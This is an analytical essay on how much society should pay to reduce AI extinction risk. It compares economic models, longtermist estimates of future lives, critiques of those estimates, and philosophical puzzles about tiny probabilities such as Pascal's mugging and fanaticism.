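With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, g/ρ is 10. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that ln C0 is about 10.76, so the sum in the inner brackets is 20.76. For a 10% risk, the payment is 1 − e^(−2.076), or 87.5% of consumption. The table compares payments with and without the boom.

| Extinction risk removed | Payment with 1.75% growth | Payment with 30% growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
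| 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 11% | 19% |
| 10% | 68% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 90% | 98% |

For small risks, the payment is nearly proportional to the risk, at about 2% of consumption for every 0.1 percentage points. It levels off for larger risks, as in Martin and Pindyck's formula.

Without the boom, removing a 10% risk would still be worth 68% of consumption, because just over half of the 20.76 units of utility at stake come from people's starting consumption. The boom adds the rest, which raises the stake by 83%.

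If people gave up 87.5% of their consumption while their incomes grew by 30% a year, they would be back at their starting level in about seven years and would keep getting richer after that. Paying to remove a 1% risk would set them back by only eight months.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that avoiding certain extinction 100 years after the takeover is worth 92% of consumption, barely more than removing a 10% risk of extinction now. At a 3% discount rate, utility in a hundred years counts for a twentieth as much as utility today.

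### When more money stops mattering

If θ is above 1, utility has an upper limit. At θ = 1.5, people in Growiec and Prettner's model start with 99.5% of the maximum possible utility, so even infinite wealth would raise their utility by less than half a percent. The boom raises the stake by about 0.28%, compared with 83% when θ = 1.

Such people would give up 99.99% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk, since they would hardly miss it. They would build the AI only if the immediate extinction risk was below 0.28%, because the expected loss from a larger risk would exceed the gain from the boom. (One passage of the paper has 0.0028%, a misprint for the 0.28% in the table of results and the discussion.) People with θ = 1 would accept a risk of up to 45%.

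Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, found the same sensitivity in a different model. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% for each year society uses it, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when the expected loss of life equals the gain from growth. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption, roughly $250,000 against $40,000.

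As people get richer, this ratio rises, and θ determines how fast. With θ = 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches ten, so society uses the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With θ = 2, the ratio reaches ten when people are only 57% richer, so society stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not start using the AI for either value of θ.

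Growiec and Prettner prefer θ = 1.5 because most studies of individual behaviour find values above 1. But Lashkari derived lower values from the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life. In the standard model, this elasticity equals θ plus the inverse of the ratio that Jones puts at six, or θ + 1/6. An elasticity of 0.5 to 1 therefore implies a θ of about 0.3 to 0.8.

This disagreement matters because two reasonable ways of estimating θ lead to opposite policies. At θ = 0.7, utility during a 30% boom grows faster than a 3% discount rate shrinks it, so the good future has infinite value and society would build the AI at any risk short of certain extinction. Growiec and Prettner concede that their model uses θ to describe both how people spread consumption over time and how willingly humanity gambles with its survival, though nobody knows whether the same number suits both.

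### Where utility reaches zero

The formula also depends on the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. Growiec and Prettner put this level at C = 1 and suggest reading it as bare subsistence. But ln C0 = 10.76 means that C0 is about 47,000, so on that reading people today would consume 47,000 times what they need to survive. The 47,000 looks like yearly consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year.

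Willingness to pay for a guarantee stays very high if people instead start at 50 times subsistence. With θ = 1, ln C0 falls to 3.9, and the payment for removing a 10% risk falls from 87.5% to 75%. With θ = 1.5, the payment falls from 99.99% to 96%.

The largest acceptable risk changes far more. The table gives it for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. In the last column, the zero point is set so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model.

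| Risk aversion (θ) | C0 = 47,000 | C0 = 50 | A year of life worth six years' consumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 68% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% | 7.8% |

The published 0.28% limit on acceptable risk is hard to defend. With θ = 1.5 and C0 = 47,000, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $20 million if the units are dollars. People's choices about dangerous jobs and airbags imply a far lower value. With Jones's value for a year of life, the limit rises more than fiftyfold, to 16%. That still rules out building the AI on a pessimist's estimate of the risk, but allows it at the 5% median from the AI Impacts survey.

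The model also assumes that everyone shares in the boom. It tracks total consumption and leaves out inequality. But Growiec and Prettner warn that large parts of the population could do badly even under a well-meaning AI. For someone whose income kept growing at 1.75%, the payments without the boom would apply.

### If AI also makes people live longer

Extra money runs into diminishing returns, but extra years of life may not. Jones allowed for this by supposing that a successful AI halves yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. (The model has a constant death rate, so its starting life expectancy is higher than the real one.)

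| Risk aversion (θ) | Acceptable risk for 10% growth | Acceptable risk for 10% growth and half the mortality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just above 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Most of the increase for cautious people comes from lower mortality. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year on top of the death rate, so halving mortality lowers the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%. That makes the future a third more valuable, which justifies a 25% risk even if nobody gets richer. Part of the gain comes from more people, because the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die.

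Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, took this argument much further, counting only people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If AI cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

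Life expectancy is a poor guide to such a choice. Few people would swap 40 fairly safe years for a 3% chance of 1,400 years and a 97% chance of dying today. Discounting later years at 3% a year lowers the highest acceptable risk of death from 97% to 44%. Bostrom then adds discounting and other complications, and lets society wait while safety research lowers the risk. The best delay is then usually less than ten years, but longer when the risk starts high and safety improves slowly.

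Longer lives can justify launching a dangerous AI, but they also multiply the value of safety research that makes it less dangerous first. Each percentage point of immediate extinction risk takes an average of 0.4 years from people who have 40 years left to live, but 14 years from people who would live 1,400 years with a safe AI.

### Paying for a small chance of the guarantee

The 87.5% is the value of a guaranteed good outcome, which no research programme can offer. Growiec and Prettner conclude from figures like this that society spends far too little on AI safety. They may well be right, but their model contains no link between spending and risk, so the conclusion also needs an estimate of how much the research would reduce the risk.

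Even a promise to limit the danger is hard to keep. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled a regulator who promises both to cap the monthly chance of catastrophe and to delay AI development by no more than a year. In the main scenario, safety research has to make the final model 57 times less dangerous. At the assumed productivity, this takes at least 17 of the 30 months available, even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. No policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, and nobody has measured its productivity. One policy that keeps both promises still leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe at the lowest productivity at which it works, compared with 75% if development runs at full speed.

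For a programme that might fail, the p in the formula is q × r. With a 1% chance of removing a 10% risk, the payment is

1 − e^(−0.001 × 20.76) ≈ 2.1%

Taking 1% of the 87.5% instead would give 0.9%, less than half the correct figure. This is because the curve is steep for small reductions in risk and has levelled off by the time it reaches 87.5%.

Here is what remains of the payment for a 10% baseline risk:

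| Chance of success (q) | θ = 1, C0 = 47,000 | θ = 1, C0 = 50 | θ = 1.5, C0 = 47,000 | θ = 1.5, C0 = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 87.5% | 75% | 99.99% | 96% |
| 10% | 19% | 13% | 99.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 81% | 7.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.01% | 2.5% | 0.08% |

(The exact payments are slightly higher, because people pay only if they survive. At θ = 1 and C0 = 47,000, a 1% chance of success is worth 2.3%.)

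In all four columns, a guaranteed good outcome is worth most of what society has. A 1% chance of one is worth anywhere from 1.4% to 81% of consumption. Most of that range comes from the 47,000, which matters little at θ = 1 but makes money nearly worthless at θ = 1.5. Without that column, the range is 1.4% to 7.8%, which is still a lot of money.

Another problem is that the payments in Growiec and Prettner's model begin when AI takes over, but society has to pay for the research before then, out of an income that hasn't yet boomed. If society instead pays over the ten years before the takeover, with θ = 1 and C0 = 47,000, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 5.8% of consumption in each of those years, or about $1.1 trillion a year for the United States.

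Valuing the same reduction at $10 million a life gives only about 1.8% of consumption a year for ten years. Growiec and Prettner's method gives three times as much, partly because of the boom and the low zero point, and partly because it counts humanity's welfare forever rather than only the remaining lives of people alive today. Even with a 3% discount rate, almost half of what is at stake in their model comes more than four decades after the takeover.

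## How the size of the future changes the answer

The value of a statistical life prices the survival of people alive now. Extinction would also mean that nobody is born afterwards, and humanity might otherwise last a very long time. *Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future are a main concern, or the main one, when choosing what to do now. For longtermists who count a future life as much as a present one, later generations make up nearly all of the stake, V.

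### How many people there could be

The best-known estimate comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003). The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. A computer built around one star, using technology that exists only in outline, might do 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain does perhaps 10¹⁷. Computers around every star could therefore run 10³⁸ human minds at once, or about 10³⁸ lives per century. If only biological humans count and each star supports ten billion of them, the figure is 10²³ lives per century.

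On the lower figure, over ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay in colonising the supercluster. Bostrom still concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so raising the probability that humanity ever colonises them by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Other estimates leave out space travel. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) discusses one from Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If a billion people lived on Earth at any given time for another billion years, there would be 10¹⁶ lives of a century each, so lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million would save 100 million lives in expectation. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives humanity only a 0.1% chance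 of lasting that billion years. With ten billion people in each century, the expected number of future people is still at least 100 trillion (10¹⁴).

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, listed a range of scenarios:

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species lasts | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
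| Earth, with conscious digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with conscious digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Someone's average depends mostly on the largest scenario they take seriously. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10³² lives, so the probabilities of smaller scenarios hardly matter. Greaves and MacAskill used 10²⁴ as their main estimate, with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ as more cautious ones. The 10¹⁸ estimate corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a chance of one in a billion from one in a million, but the choice between them changes V a thousandfold.

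### The break-even chance

Greaves and MacAskill applied these figures to AI. They put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century (r) at 0.1% or more, and estimated that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would remove at least 1% of that risk (q). The spending would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. They compared this with spending on malaria nets, which saves a life for about $4,000, or about 250,000 lives per $1 billion.

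| People counted | Lives saved by $1 billion of AI research | Chance of success (q) needed to match malaria nets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion alive today | 80,000 | 3% |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 billion | 1 in 400,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10 trillion | 1 in 4 billion |
| 10²⁴ | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 4 quadrillion |

Because the ceiling price is q × r × V, counting ten times as many people raises it tenfold and lowers the break-even chance tenfold. If only people alive today count, the AI research does a third as much good as the nets. With 10¹⁴ people it does 4,000 times as much, so it would still do more good than the nets even if the 1% figure were far too high. This matters because Greaves and MacAskill say they have no hard quantitative evidence for that figure.

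Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate from Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction this century. If there are 100 trillion future people, that saves an expected 50 million lives at $400 each, or about $4 per year of life if people live for a century. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, it saves an expected 4,000 lives at $5 million each. That is expensive for a charity, but less than US agencies pay to save an American life.

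### The best budget

A larger stake has a much weaker effect on the best budget if returns diminish quickly. Write A for the ceiling price of a programme with unlimited funds, and k for how fast the money works. On the exponential curve, the next dollar after spending x is worth kA × e^(−kx), which equals one dollar when

x = ln(kA) / k

Each tenfold increase in the stake multiplies A by ten and raises the best budget by the same amount, ln(10)/k. In the earlier example with a best budget of $54 billion, 1/k is about $10 billion, so each tenfold increase adds about $23 billion to the best budget.

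Jones tested a modest version of this by adding one future generation the size of today's population. A newborn has about twice as many years ahead as the average American, who is about 40, so Jones valued each future life at twice a present one. This raised the best budget from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Jones describes the change as a tripling of the stake, but 29.5% corresponds to a 3.7-fold increase. The calculation seems to have lowered the value of present lives for the ten-year wait, but not the value of future lives. A true tripling gives 27.4%.

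The extra generation matters more once the units are consistent. At Jones's baseline risk of 1%, it raises the best budget from zero to about 5% of GDP a year.

The table shows how the budget grows with the stake under three earlier sets of assumptions. The last column uses Jones's model with consistent units and a 10% risk.

| Stake multiplied by | Exponential returns, cheap research | Logarithmic returns | Jones's model, share of GDP each year |
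| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $54 billion | $167 billion | 15.8% |
| 10 | $77 billion | $1.67 trillion | 39.5% |
| 100 | $100 billion | $16.7 trillion | 60.5% |
| 1,000 | $123 billion | $100 trillion | 77.5% |

On the logarithmic curve, the best budget rises in proportion to the stake until it reaches $100 trillion, the most that the solution could cost in that example. Returns are exponential in Jones's model, but safety is so expensive that each tenfold increase in the stake adds roughly a fifth of national income to the best budget. A very large future justifies only a moderate budget if research is cheap and its returns fall off fast, but otherwise it can justify taking most of what people have.

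### Discounting future lives

With a constant discount rate, the length of the future barely affects its total value. At 3% a year, a benefit that continues forever is worth about 33 years of that benefit now, and at 1% it is worth 100 years. A thousand-year future is therefore worth nearly as much as a billion-year future. At 3%, one life today also outweighs more than two million lives five centuries from now.

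Greaves and colleagues accept discounting for money, because people will probably be richer later and an extra pound will do less for them. They reject it for happiness and suffering. Given a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and two people in a hundred years, they would save the two, which is hard to disagree with. The remaining reason to give the future less weight is that later people may never exist, but this lowers the expected number of lives rather than the value of each one.

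Bostrom thought his conclusion could still hold with some discounting, but the supercluster figures hold only if the discount rate is extremely low. Most of the supercluster's stars are more than ten million light years away, so nobody from Earth can live near them for at least ten million years. At a discount rate of a thousandth of one percent a year, 10³⁸ lives that far in the future count for less than one life today.

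### Dangers that come after AI

Humanity could survive AI and then die out in some other way. Suppose the risk of extinction is the same in every century, and call it h (which earlier stood for the chance that research backfires). Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − h, the next one as well with probability (1 − h)², and so on. The expected number of centuries that people survive is

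(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + … = (1 − h) / h

At a risk of 20% per century this is four centuries, and at 0.1% it is 999.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad used this model to show that removing all of this century's risk, but none of the later risk, adds exactly one century to the expected future, whatever h is. The expected future rises from (1 − h)/h to 1/h centuries. A higher risk gives a safety programme more to remove but shortens the future it protects, and the two effects cancel. People who think humanity is in great danger therefore have less reason than they suppose to call its future astronomically valuable.

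AI accounts for only part of h, the total risk per century. Each percentage point of risk that a programme removes is worth 1% of the expected future, which is 1/h centuries long. With a 20% risk and ten billion lives per century, the expected number of future lives, V, is 50 billion. That is about six times the present population, but a tiny fraction of Greaves and MacAskill's 100 trillion. Their $1 billion of spending would then save 500,000 lives, only twice as many as the same money would save through malaria nets. For V to reach 100 trillion, the risk in later centuries would have to be about 1 in 10,000 per century.

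Thorstad also tried assumptions that favour the longtermist, but they give very large gains only when the risk is already low. If the value of each century grows linearly, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century when the risk is 20%, and 50 times as much when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the gains are 4.5 and about 50,000 times the value of the present century. If value stays constant and the risk is 20%, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century gains only five ninths of the present century's value.

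The same problem affects Bostrom's billion-year estimate. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk has to be below about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad gives 1.6, a small error.) Thorstad also reworked a published estimate that spending $250 billion on preventing pandemics would save a year of life for $18 to $50. If the money reduces only this century's pandemic risk, the cost per year of life is $35,000 to $100,000 when the total risk is 20% per century, and $1,800 to $5,000 when it is 1%. Even the lower range is well above the roughly $100 that the best global health charities need to save a year of life.

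A 20% risk per century makes little difference to someone who already discounts the future at 3% a year, because it acts like adding only 0.22 percentage points to that rate. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the share of consumption worth paying to remove a 10% AI risk falls from 87.5% to 86.6%.

### Whether friendly AI would end the danger

Longtermists can reply that the risk will not stay high. On this view, which Thorstad calls the *time of perils* hypothesis, humanity faces a few dangerous centuries, and if it survives them the risk falls to a very low level. Friendly AI is an obvious candidate for lowering it. A system far more capable than people might detect new diseases early, help prevent wars, and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. Greaves and colleagues note that such a system could last indefinitely, because people or the system itself could copy its code to new hardware.

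Let p be the probability that surviving AI ends the dangerous period, and let m be the risk per century afterwards. The stake is then roughly

p/m + (1 − p)/h centuries

If p is 1%, m is one in a million and h is 20%, the first term is 10,000 centuries and the second is about five. A 1% chance that the reply is right therefore restores the full 100 trillion lives. Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported, but a sceptic has to put p below about 1 in 200,000 to make the first term smaller than the second. Thorstad's argument is strongest against people who never noticed they were relying on the hypothesis, and weaker against those who give it a modest probability and accept the expected-value calculation.

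Treating success in AI safety as a lasting guarantee of a good future assumes that the risk of catastrophe will stay very low afterward. A reliable method for building safe AI would not ensure this, since a careless company could ignore the method and a government could still start a nuclear war. For humanity to have even odds of lasting a million years, the total risk from all causes would have to stay below about 1 in 14,000 per century. People or AI systems would have to keep preventing every kind of catastrophe for that whole period.

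This affects which q to use. Research may have a 1% chance of getting humanity safely through the arrival of advanced AI but a much lower chance of producing permanent protection. Multiplying the 1% by the value of permanent protection overstates the value of the research, unless humanity is likely to get that protection anyway if it survives the arrival of AI.

Lasting power can also preserve a bad outcome. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian leader who uses AI police and an AI army to prevent rebellion, then hands control to an AI with the same goals. A system strong enough to stop every future catastrophe could probably also keep such a regime in power. Research that makes AI obedient protects the future only if the people giving the orders can be trusted with that much power.

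### Whether the effects last

The effects of most actions become impossible to predict within decades. Greaves and MacAskill accept this, but argue that some states of the world persist once they begin. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one such lasting state, and rule by a very powerful AI could be another.

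Even then, later events might erase a programme's effect. Humanity could go extinct anyway, or another civilisation could settle the same stars if humans never did. If such events have a 1% chance of happening each century, the effect lasts about 100 centuries on average. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney included such events in models that compare long-term and short-term projects. The long-term projects still did well when judged by expected value alone, but on some assumptions this result depended heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous futures.

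The forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that the effects of reducing near-term extinction risk fade almost to nothing. It compares getting humanity through one more year with keeping a person alive for a tiny fraction of a lifetime, which would hardly change their life expectancy. The comparison works if the danger is still there the following year. But if AI is a one-time danger, getting through it would be more like surviving the only dangerous operation of one's life. A person who does that gains decades, and humanity would gain far more time.

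*Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, by Alexandrie and Eden, examines the usual assumption that losses from extinction are permanent but the population recovers from anything smaller. If a population that loses 1% of its members instead stays 1% smaller forever, saving a child from malaria adds descendants in every later generation, just as preventing extinction does. Both projects then get the same multiplier, and the break-even chance for Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion goes back to 3%, however long the future is. Greaves and MacAskill left the long-run effects of malaria nets out of their comparison. If land or food limits the population, it returns to the same level after a smaller loss, and only extinction is permanent.

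### Whether extra people count

All these totals assume that adding happy people to the world is good, not just making existing people happy. People who hold a *person-affecting* view disagree, because they think extinction is bad for the people it kills but not for those who are never born. On that view, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates that extinction would take away 247 billion years of life, based on 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left. A hundred trillion future lives of 70 years each would contain about 28,000 times as many years.

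Bostrom argued that the person-affecting stake might still be astronomical, because some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the resources of other galaxies. He thought it overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below 1%. But these people would also have a reason to hurry, since they could die of old age while researchers were making AI safer.

Greaves and colleagues instead reply that AI might shape the lives of people who will exist in any case, so even someone who sees no value in creating people should want AI to have good values. This reply works if we can compare two possible populations and prefer the happier one. It fails on a strict person-affecting view because, as Bostrom notes, almost any large action changes which people are born. The people in the better future would not have been worse off in the other one, because they would not have existed.

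Public opinion is divided and easily changed. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about the long term, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that life in the future would be much better than it is today.

The argument also assumes that future lives will be good. If there is a 60% chance of a good future and a 40% chance of an equally bad one, the expected value of survival, V, is only a fifth of what it would be if a good future were certain. That is a small reduction when estimates of V differ by factors of billions. But if a bad future is more likely than a good one, V becomes negative and preventing extinction does harm on balance. Research that makes the future better, and not merely longer, would still be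 valuable in that case.

### Whether the argument demands too much

Shulman and Thornley, who use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue for spending, object that the longtermist argument "overshoots". If the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, even a minute reduction in risk is worth almost any sacrifice today. A government that followed the argument might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to fund these measures, and voters would soon remove it.

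Counting future lives can produce unreasonably large spending figures. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports that valuing three quadrillion present and future lives at just $50,000 each would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence, over nine times the world economy. That figure implies a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 200,000, about 500 times the risk in Matheny's example. Using Matheny's risk lowers the limit to $1.5 trillion a year, which is still absurd for asteroids.

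Shulman and Thornley add that the extra sacrifices would achieve little, because the best projects already pass a normal cost-benefit test and many of the others reduce the same risks. They imagine a 10% chance that an engineered virus starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

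Whether this holds for AI depends on the returns to research. If returns are exponential and research is cheap, the ordinary best budget already buys nearly all of the possible reduction in risk, so a longtermist budget adds almost nothing. If returns are logarithmic, the ordinary budget buys only about 54% of that reduction, so longtermists have a good reason to ask for more.

Toby Ord, whose risk estimates Shulman and Thornley use, disagreed that longtermism leads to extreme policies. He pointed out that most people already believe others matter equally wherever they were born, but do not conclude that a government may demand unlimited sacrifices to help foreigners. A longtermist can likewise accept limits on what the present generation must give up, and especially on what it may be forced to give up. People can also care about extinction for reasons other than the number of future lives,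 such as not wanting to be the generation that ends a line of thousands of generations. Ord himself proposed a modest budget, raising spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold from less than a thousandth of a percent of world output, with 1% as a possible long-term target.

One of the pair answered that they were objecting to the argument from the vast number of future people, and that a government can't use Ord's other reasons to decide how much risk reduction to require for each $1 billion. Ord is right that a longtermist need not support extreme sacrifices, but once limits on sacrifice determine the budget, the budget depends little on whether the future holds 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴ people.

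Shulman and Thornley suggest asking what people alive today would willingly pay to benefit later generations. If each American gave $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion, which they think could pay for extensive refuges for surviving a catastrophe. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the modest view that the standard arguments support from one that calls for much larger investments. Earlier, Greaves and MacAskill were unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best long-term projects.

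## Whether to act on very small probabilities

In a satirical argument for hurrying to build friendly AI, humanity could have 10⁵² descendants if it survives, and hurrying has at least a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of saving it, roughly the chance of tossing 133 heads in a row. Multiplying the number of descendants by that chance gives a trillion lives. A good charity can save a life for $3,000, so by this argument the project is worth up to $3 quadrillion, or about 24 years of world output.

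The satirist then offers to do the job in ten or twenty years for $1 million a year, with at least a 10⁻⁴⁸ chance of success. That comes to 10,000 expected lives, worth $30 million at the same price, so even the twenty-year version, which costs $20 million, passes the test.

Each step in this argument is ordinary. The 10⁻⁴⁰ is a risk reduction, q × r, and the 10⁵² is a stake, V. Greaves and MacAskill also judged AI research against what it costs to save a life through a health charity. If the conclusion is absurd, at least one step must be wrong in this case.

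The price of $3,000 per life doesn't hold for the larger sum, because no charity could save a trillion people when only eight billion are alive. But that doesn't affect the request for $1 million a year. The estimate of 10⁵² future people may be far too high, as any such estimate may be, but the satirist could make up for a smaller future by claiming a slightly better chance, since nobody can tell a chance of 10⁻⁴⁸ from one of 10⁻⁴⁵.

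The weakest part of the satirist's argument is the probability, "at least 10⁻⁴⁰". It has to be the chance that hurrying prevents extinction minus the chance that it causes extinction. To know that the difference is positive, someone would have to compare the two chances to 40 decimal places, and a rushed AI project is probably more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it. This is a good reason to reject the satirist's proposal, but it doesn't settle what to do when an action really does have a tiny net chance of doing good.

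### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal’s Mugging*, showed that finite stakes raise a similar problem. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows are a notation for huge numbers. With one arrow fewer, 3↑↑↑3 is already a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) containing 7.6 trillion threes. The threat is very unlikely to be real, but it involves so many deaths that someone who maximises expected value has to pay.

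One reply is that bigger promises and threats are less believable. Pascal tries this in Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, a short dialogue. He sees perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will take his wallet and return the next day with ten times the money, and a much smaller chance of 2,000 times the money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks Pascal how likely he thinks the mugger is to keep *any* promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. His wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, an expected gain of 100 days in exchange for one. Pascal hands over the wallet. His mistake was to give the same probability for every possible promise, which let the mugger choose a prize large enough to make up for the low probability.

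Yudkowsky doubted that lowering the probability for bigger claims would be enough. One standard method assigns lower probabilities to hypotheses whose shortest descriptions are longer. But 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky wouldn't pay the mugger, but had no satisfactory explanation for refusing. His worry was partly about AI, since a machine that only maximised expected value would have no instinct to dismiss the threat.

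Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of Pascal's mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret group is about to release a deadly plague, and that the local brewery, which also makes vaccines, needs £2 for its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague a chance of one in a billion, and the rest of the story one in a million. Since 10 quadrillion people could live in the future, buying the stranger a pint saves ten lives in expectation. The descendant objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early in some other way. But even if the chance of that is 99%, the pint still saves a tenth of a life in expectation, which is very good value for £2.

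Balfour's mugger then points out that every action has some tiny chance of causing or preventing extinction. Someone driving to one shop rather than another might collide with a diplomat who is on the way to sign a peace treaty. Pascal answers that such chances cancel out, but they are unlikely to cancel exactly, and when the stakes are this large, even a tiny difference matters more than which shop has better groceries.

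Philosophers call the principle behind these cases *fanaticism*. It is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a modest good that is certain, however tiny the chance. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no limit on how valuable an outcome can be must accept this view.

### Reckless, timid or circular

Rejecting fanaticism is hard. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. He then keeps making such offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

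| Deal | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 13,809 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ | 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap looks like an excellent trade, but someone who makes all of them gives up a guaranteed year of life and almost certainly dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of these properties:

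- It is *reckless*, which is nearly the same as fanatical. A tiny enough chance of a big enough prize can beat any sure thing.
- It is *timid*. At some point, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a very slight fall in its probability.
- It is *non-transitive*. Each deal can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. Someone who also prefers the first deal to the last has preferences that run in a circle.

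A transitive ranking of gambles that isn't timid must be reckless. If the ranking isn't timid, there is always a prize large enough to justify a slight cut in probability. A finite number of such cuts can take the probability from certainty to any level above zero. Because the ranking is transitive, it must then rank the final gamble above the original sure thing, which is recklessness.

Recklessness has problems beyond seeming unwise. In the St Petersburg game, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Judged by expected value, the gamble is therefore better than every one of its possible prizes, and whatever the player wins, they would rather give it back and play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory ranks some gamble above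 all its possible results in this way, unless it violates the principle that one gamble is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case.

They also show that, on weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. The satirist then applies this reasoning to friendly AI, arguing that it deserves infinite money because there is some chance of infinitely many future lives.

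### The defence of fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) accepts that fanaticism seems absurd but argues that rejecting it is worse. Its main example is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria or fund research into computing with an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Most people would choose the malaria charity. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable, even for probabilities much larger than this one. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

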